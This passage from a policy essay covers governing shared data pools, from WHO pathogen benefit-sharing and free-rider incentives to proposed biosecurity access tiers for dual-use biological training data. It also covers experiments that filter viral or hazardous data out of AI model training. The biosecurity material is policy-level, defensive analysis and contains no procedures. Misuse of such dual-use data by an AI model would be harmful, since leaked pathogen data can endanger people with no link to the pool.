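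The main dispute is over contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts that would commit users to sharing benefits from the moment they got access. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round raised the subject. The EU and other industrialised countries objected to imposing full duties on everyone from the earliest stage of research. They argued that strict terms would slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to bypass the system (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The limit on s rests on the same argument, that users will go elsewhere if the duties are too burdensome.

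The Africa Group and the EU each had a proposal under discussion in July. Both proposals would give each sample a permanent identifier that stays linked to its sequences, and would make users accept binding terms. The Africa Group wants the countries that supply pathogens to keep control of the samples and raw data. The EU wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, so that as many users as possible take part. The proposals also differ on whether users must register and whether they may download the raw data. Allowing downloads would make the terms much harder to enforce later, for the same reasons as at UK Biobank.

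In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International proposes applying benefit-sharing duties when a government authorises or buys the finished product. He thinks negotiators are looking for leverage in the wrong place, because companies can often get the same pathogen from another source and it may be impractical to track who used which sequence. Under his proposal, a vaccine maker would owe the same benefits wherever it got its data, so it would gain nothing by avoiding WHO's system.

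### The free rider on safety

Restricting access stops an organisation from using the pool without contributing, as long as the records don't leak. Suppose the fitness start-up from the earlier example gets a complete leaked copy of a ten-member pool whose duties cost 2. Each member gains 10 − 5 − 2 = 3, while the start-up gains the full 10 because it pays nothing. It can charge less than the members for a similar product, or spend what it saves on computing power.

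The stolen copy is worth 7 more than membership, so if the authorities catch one offender in 20, the penalty must be over 140 to make theft unattractive. That is 28 times what a member spends each year on its contribution. Many firms would obey the law even if the penalty were lower, but the steward needs to worry about the firms that wouldn't.

A developer that trains on an unrestricted copy is harder to deal with because it breaks no rule. Anyone who downloaded CommonPool could train on it without accepting a steward's safety duties. Members of a stricter pool may then reasonably ask why they should pay for tests that their competitors skip.

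Members are also tempted to skip duties that benefit the whole group. Suppose a security check costs one member 2 and prevents harm worth 0.5 to each of the ten members. Each check has a total benefit of 5, but the member that pays for it gets only 0.5. All ten would gain from a rule that makes everyone do the check, but each would gain even more if it alone skipped the check. The closure of UK Biobank's platform caused this kind of shared harm by stopping the work of thousands of researchers who had followed the rules. A steward can cite the closure to argue for such duties, but it still needs audits to make sure members carry them out.

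### Subsidy, procurement and law

Public bodies can raise the limit on safety duties by making membership cheaper, making it more valuable or making the alternatives less attractive. The table applies each approach to the pool with ten members and v = 3.

| Measure | What it changes | Most the duties can cost | Who can still avoid them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2 | Anyone with another source |
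| A subsidy of 2 for each member | The net cost of contributing falls from 5 to 3 | 4 | Users of leaked or unrestricted copies |
| Public contracts worth 2 to each member | Membership becomes more valuable | 4 | Developers that don't sell to public bodies |
| A law that imposes the same duties on every user | The other source now costs s as well | 5 | Developers abroad, and those that nobody catches |

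The law allows the heaviest safety duties because members can't escape them by leaving the pool. If s is the burden of those duties, a member gets 5 − s inside the pool and 3 − s outside it, so staying is better however large s is. Once s exceeds 5, organisations would rather do without the data.

Subsidy is the easiest of the three to introduce, and funders spent heavily on it in 2026. In October, Biohub, a research organisation in California, announced a $1.8 billion effort with US agencies, Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta to produce open biological data for training AI. The total includes computing and existing datasets as well as cash (Biohub, *Open data for predictive AI models of biology*, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation is supporting more than $125 million in grants for shared datasets. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) justify the grants by arguing that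 no single institution may have enough incentive or capacity to pay for some valuable datasets.

The ten organisations face the same problem. If their pool is open to all, each loses 4 by contributing. A funder could persuade all ten by paying each slightly more than 4, and would get a pool worth 100 for a little over 40. Money alone may not be enough when contributors are companies with secrets to protect. In *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push*, Constantin (2026) quotes Biohub's Alex Rives: "We have to have some incentive for commercial players".

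Subsidised open data can also make safety duties harder to impose elsewhere. If developers can get good biological data with few conditions, v rises for every gated pool that holds similar data. Funders can avoid this by paying for data that goes into a gated pool. Sovereign AI, a programme backed by the British government, is giving a company £1.57 million to measure immune cells in 80,000 UK Biobank blood samples, about £20 a sample. The results will go back to UK Biobank for approved researchers, according to EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026). UK Biobank's existing terms can then cover the new data.

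Procurement rules work best where the state is the main customer. If the NHS bought heart models only from developers that could document their training data and prove they had met the data's conditions, the medical software company would have a strong reason to stay in the heart pool. The life insurer would have no such reason, because it uses the model itself and sells nothing to the NHS. Small developers might struggle with the paperwork, so the NHS should ask for records that the pool's terms already require them to keep.

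A law is the best way to impose duties that protect strangers, since members have the least reason to pay for those themselves. Love's proposal suggests how to write one. A medical regulator could require every heart-risk model sold to hospitals to pass the same test for memorised records, whatever data the developer used. The regulator wouldn't have to prove where the data came from, and a developer couldn't avoid the test by leaving the pool. But the test wouldn't show whether patients had agreed to the use of their records, and a rule about sales wouldn't cover a model posted online for free.

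Legislatures can also compel organisations to contribute, as the European Health Data Space will do with hospitals. This prevents hospitals from withholding data but gives them no reason to prepare it well. A hospital required to share its heart scans may not spend money correcting the labels first, so a public funder would probably still have to pay for that work.

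## Data that could help cause mass harm

Paying or forcing laboratories to share data could be a serious mistake if the data would help someone make a more dangerous virus. Dual-use data has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. For example, the virus measurements that could train a dangerous model also help researchers design vaccines.

A steward can still protect other patients after one heart patient's record leaks, but guarding the remaining copies of a dangerous dataset achieves little after one copy leaks, because that copy can reach everyone who wants it. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) therefore calls for controls on powerful new biological datasets before they spread. An attacker would still need a capable model, laboratory skills and materials, so a leak doesn't make an attack inevitable.

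Most of the possible victims also have no connection with the pool. Patients in the heart pool can withdraw their records, but someone who dies in a pandemic may never have heard of the pool whose data contributed to it. The members have little financial reason to pay for precautions, as with other duties that protect outsiders.

### How the risk grows with each copy

Suppose n organisations each hold a copy of a dataset, and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

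1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The figures below are illustrative and assume that p is 0.1%.

| Organisations with a copy | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 1,500 | 78% | Nearly 100% |

About 1,500 institutions could download UK Biobank's data before August 2024, so the last row is a realistic size for a popular dataset.

Real leaks aren't independent. If all the holders use the same software, one flaw could expose many copies at once. For a given risk per holder, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one leak in a year, because more of the leaks happen in the same years. But holders also differ, and thieves can look for the weakest. If 49 of the 50 holders each have a 0.1% risk and the other has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 14%.

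A 0.1% annual chance of a leak per holder (p) may also be too low. Before the marketplace listings, UK Biobank's data had 197 known exposures in less than a year, and the charity had supplied data to more than 4,000 projects. That is roughly 5 exposures for every 100 projects, although the government considered most of the exposures minor. At a tenth of that rate, or 0.5% per holder, 50 holders would have a 22% chance of at least one leak each year.

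The most direct way to reduce the risk is to allow fewer copies. A steward that keeps the data in a secure research environment may need only one copy, but that copy becomes a more attractive target, and anyone who can export files from the environment could still leak the data.

### Five levels of control

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend watermarks for sensitive biological data. They also propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI model could learn from it.

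| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads and alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity | The same, plus physical security keys and watermarks |
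| BDL-3 | Dangerous traits of viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use | The same, plus a secure research environment, decoys and checks on how each user types |
| BDL-4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who pass screening in advance | The same, plus facial recognition and a full record of where the data came from |

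The vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0 and stay open. The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers don't correspond, so an experiment in a level 4 laboratory doesn't necessarily produce BDL-4 data.

Some of the safeguards address weaknesses that UK Biobank's breach exposed. A system that recognises how a researcher types and moves the mouse might notice a colleague using the same login. But it needs months of activity to learn each person's habits, so it would protect new accounts poorly. Stewards also don't yet have good records of normal behaviour, so alerts for unusual activity, such as a surge in downloads the week before someone leaves a job, would produce many false alarms.

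The proposal also covers trained models. Researchers who train a model on highly hazardous data inside a secure environment couldn't take the model's weights out. For other models, the steward could require safety tests before release and make developers agree to limits on how they offer the model. These terms are stricter than UK Biobank's rule on AI models, which is mainly about privacy.

A steward who merges datasets might have to assign the combined data a higher level. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the rules should take account of the amount of data, so two datasets that are each below a threshold could cross it together. The method for combining consent codes wouldn't raise the level, because it only carries over conditions the sources already have. The steward of a pool of virus data would need to reclassify the whole pool whenever a laboratory adds data.

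Labels could also help thieves, because a public list of BDL-4 datasets would show them what is most worth stealing. A steward might share such a list only with approved researchers.

### Who would classify the data

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the detailed rules and revise them regularly. A laboratory's data would then go through these steps:

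1. The lead researcher chooses a level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the board.
2. A committee at the institution or in the region reviews the choice by a guaranteed deadline.
3. The board, or a group of its members, reviews the most worrying kinds of experiment itself.
4. A researcher who disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

The deadline and the appeal are responses to complaints about NIH's data access committees. The committees can take months to decide, and challenging their decisions is difficult or impossible. Scientists have found some of those decisions arbitrary, as some GISAID users found GISAID's.

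The board would be separate from NIH because an agency that funds research may judge its risks too leniently. The board's rules would also bind private companies. Many earlier US rules on dangerous research applied only to institutions with government grants, although companies also study pathogens and build biological models.

The draft's definitions of the levels use the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which its authors criticise in US policy. Under that policy, scientists must judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, and the authors object that this leaves too much to individual judgement. They expect the board to replace the phrase in their own definitions with objective criteria, such as the family of virus and the amount of data. Until it does, two laboratories could reasonably give the same data different levels.

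Researchers who classify data before an experiment are classifying results that nobody has seen. Those results can be more dangerous than the experiment's designers expected, so researchers should check the classification again before they share anything.

Small laboratories couldn't afford secure environments with enough computing power to train large models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees going toward its running costs. If Congress doesn't act, they suggest that NIH and similar agencies abroad write initial rules for the researchers they fund.

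The idea of controlling access has wider support than this particular scheme. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that researchers endorsed an earlier, more general call for a system of data access control, not the framework itself, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports in putting their number at more than 100. The call followed a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists discussed the safety of genetic engineering. The five levels are a later attempt to design such a system.

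### Does leaving data out make a model less capable?

Controls on data are worthwhile only if models need that data to become dangerous. Some developers of biological models have already left data on viruses out of training, which gives a rough test of whether models need it.

EvolutionaryScale excluded a large set of viral proteins when it trained the open version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins. The open model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but lost little ability with other proteins. The developers of Evo 2, the genomic model that Mao and colleagues attacked, left out viruses that infect complex organisms. Evo 2 did poorly on tests involving viruses that infect people, but nobody has trained an otherwise identical model on data that includes the missing viruses, so it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from the exclusion.

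Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins. In one test, they had each model rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. A perfect match scores 1, and a ranking unrelated to the measurements scores about 0.

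For the largest model, leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed the score on others. This effect grew with model size. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the ordinary models' score on viral proteins by 0.196, but the filtered models' score by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the ordinary ones.

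This is strong evidence that developers can weaken a model in one area without weakening it everywhere. But the effect differed greatly between viruses. One virus family accounted for most of the average loss, and it was the only one where the researchers could be confident that the model got worse at ranking mutations. A steward shouldn't assume that excluding data works equally well for every virus.

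The experiment also removed whole groups of viral proteins, including many that pose no special danger. It didn't test whether the much smaller datasets at BDL-3 and BDL-4 give a model extra ability. The case for the strictest controls therefore still rests more on biological reasoning than on experiments.

Rathi and Radford (2026) found similar effects in language models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual words and word fragments about medicine did less damage to the models' other abilities than removing whole documents. Their largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much computing as unfiltered models to reach the same level in medicine. The method also worked when some of the text was mislabeled, as long as the developer used enough computing for training. That matters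 for a pool with billions of documents, because nobody could check every label.

Filtering training data is better at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text about a stand-in for biological threats kept that knowledge out of language models, but that filtering doesn't seem to prevent toxic language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. The suggested explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents. A model may also need to see some bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. A steward can therefore leave out dangerous facts, but the developer still has to train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

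Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried exclusion on a much larger model in 2026. It planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

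The small effect likely has two causes. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so the cuts couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Exclusion probably works best when a developer does it from the start and the dangerous subject overlaps little with what the model is for.

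Later training can give a model some of the abilities that excluding the data was meant to prevent, so exclusion works best when the data is hard to get. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the most dangerous data would therefore make it safer to release models openly.

### What is already public

Much of the relevant data is already on the internet. The Belfer Center lists the main databases of biological sequences, structures and functions as mostly or entirely open. A steward that restricted access to its own copy of public data would hinder honest researchers and hardly affect anyone else.

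Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and would apply their rules only to new data. New data could still matter a great deal, because a shortage of large, accurate and well-labelled datasets is holding back biological models. Producing such data takes laboratories, money and skill, which makes it easier to control than a computer program that anyone can write.

Biohub and its partners are about to spend heavily on open data for biological AI. Most of the data will presumably be harmless, but someone should classify it before it is published, while that is still useful. If existing public data is already enough to train a dangerous model, though, controls on new data will come too late.

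### What models can work out from permitted data

A model might also learn dangerous things from harmless data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its training data, but acknowledge this could be wrong. Some models already use a virus's genetic sequence alone to predict how well it will do, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If models can generalise widely from sequences, the levels will need revision.

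The protein experiment partly supports both sides. Models that never trained on viral proteins still got better at predicting viral mutations as they grew, so they were learning something useful from other proteins. But they improved much less than the ordinary models, and the gap widened with size. If larger models could easily make up for missing data, the gap should have narrowed.

That trend may not continue. The largest model in the experiment had 3 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion. Researchers are also combining biological models with general-purpose reasoning models, which might infer things that a protein model can't. The Pathogen Data Board would have to repeat such experiments as models improve, and relax controls that no longer make a difference.

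The Belfer Center reports that AI companies increasingly train biological models on AI-generated synthetic data, which imitates real measurements. If a model has learned from restricted data, the synthetic data it produces could contain some of the same information. A steward should therefore classify synthetic data by what a model could learn from it.

### COVID-19 and the exemption for outbreaks

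Access controls could delay the response to a new disease. Turner, in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, researchers around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used the early data to choose vaccine candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March.

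Turner thinks some of those early studies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. If approval had taken 19 weeks, which is one estimate for UK Biobank, a laboratory that applied on 10 January would have got access around 22 May, ten weeks after WHO's declaration.

Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw the problem and proposed lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. Turner replies that nobody knew in January 2020 how large the outbreak would become. An expert panel would have had to decide while the evidence was unclear, possibly before it had met.

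Governments could write the exemption so that it doesn't depend on a meeting. For example, the restrictions could lapse automatically when a national health agency reports a new virus spreading between people, unless the board objects within 48 hours. But health agencies investigate many outbreaks that soon end, and data published during one of them would stay public afterwards.

Clearing laboratories in advance would be safer. The Belfer Center recommends faster access for accredited academic, medical and public-interest researchers. If the steward also cleared vaccine makers and ran emergency drills with them, those companies could get new data within hours without anyone posting it online. Some useful researchers would still not be cleared, so the steward would need staff who could add a laboratory in a day.

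This would remove most of the delay for the laboratories on the list, but people outside it still couldn't help. In a fast-moving pandemic, losing their help could cause more deaths than the controls prevent, so it makes sense to publish at least the basic data needed for tests and vaccines.

### Countries that don't join

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. A laboratory in a country without such rules could publish the same kind of data, and researchers everywhere could download it.

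Nuclear secrecy is an imperfect precedent for controlling biological data. American law restricts certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists. The Belfer Center notes that no equivalent rule covers biological data, and that dangerous biological knowledge is closely tied to medicine and industry. A government that restricted virology in the same way would lose much of the research it needs to fight disease.

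Competition between countries makes agreement harder. In January 2025 the US government put export controls on some advanced laboratory equipment, partly to limit the data that rival countries can produce. The Belfer Center also wants federal reviews of foreign access to high-risk datasets. These measures may make sense for the country that adopts them, but they give other governments less reason to cooperate. The unfinished WHO annex on sharing pathogens shows how slow international talks can be.

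An agreement among a few countries would be useful even without a global treaty if only a few countries can produce the data. According to the Belfer Center, a small number of laboratories hold most of the sequence and function data on pathogens. Rules in the countries where those laboratories operate could prevent many releases of this data. The benefit would shrink as equipment became cheaper and more laboratories could make the same measurements.

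Competing companies have the same problem as countries. On Moonshot's hacking test, an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so anyone who wanted more hacking ability than K3.1 Pro offers could download DeepSeek's model instead.

### The National Academies against the 2026 proposals

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, were more sceptical about restricting data. Their report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that nobody can identify in advance which data points would give a model a dangerous ability. The same data might help a model predict that one virus is more harmful and that another, used to deliver a vaccine, won't cause disease. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hold back research. The report instead recommends that federal agencies pay for high-quality public datasets and keep good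 records of where the data came from.

The 2026 experiments weaken part of this argument. Removing viral proteins from the training data did very little harm to the models' performance on other proteins, so researchers who study cancer or crops might hardly notice. But vaccine researchers would lose the models' ability to work with viral proteins, which they rely on, so the National Academies' objection still holds for them.

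Managed access partly addresses this concern, because approved researchers could still train on the restricted data. The remaining disagreement is over whether a board can define a small enough set of dangerous data. If it can, most biologists will never have to deal with the rules. If the board has to restrict all data on viruses to be safe, the burdens will be much closer to those the National Academies feared.

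Two other proposals from 2026 cover more kinds of biological data. The Belfer Center wants a central federal office to set common standards, store biological data and manage access to it. It also wants developers of the most advanced models to disclose which categories of biological data they trained on. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, focuses more on problems with existing rules. It proposes replacing federal agencies' incompatible data agreements with one tiered system, starting with a trial led by the Department of Energy.

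The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, focuses on models instead of data. Its framework sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and requires stricter checks on users who want the weights than on those who only use the tool online.

| Proposal | What it would control | Who would be in charge |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Quality and records, with data kept public where possible | Agencies that fund research |
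| Bloomfield and colleagues | A narrow set of new pathogen data | An independent board |
| Belfer Center | Biological datasets, according to their risk | A central federal office |
| Judd | Access to federal biological data | A committee of several agencies |
| NTI | Biological AI tools | The tools' developers, with outside support |

In June 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation to make biological data a strategic national resource. But when the Belfer Center published its report in August, the US still had no federal framework for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the BDL proposal, told Axios that developers had no expert-backed guidance and had to make their "best guess" about what to exclude.

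The Belfer Center sees dbGaP, NIH's genetic archive, as a good template for tiered access. But dbGaP's committees would need new skills, because NIH designed its rules mainly to protect the privacy of the people whose data it holds. A committee can check that a project follows a consent form without knowing whether the resulting AI model could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

All of Us, an NIH health research programme, offers a closer precedent for controlling models. Researchers can train a model in its secure environment but can't take the model out, and the programme doesn't let them use its data to train outside models. The National Academies doubt that this approach suits biological data in general, because it limits what AI developers can do, but controls on the most dangerous data are meant to impose that limit.

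Pressure from researchers can also lead developers to loosen restrictions. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, only as an online service for non-commercial research. After scientists criticised the limited access, the company published the code and let eligible researchers request the weights.

Universities add to that pressure. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Turner, who serves on academic promotion committees, explains that these committees reward openly published code and models but mostly don't value a managed release. A laboratory that restricts access also has to pay to run the access service for years. A funder that wants academics to accept controls should cover that cost and count a managed release as a publication when it awards the next grant.
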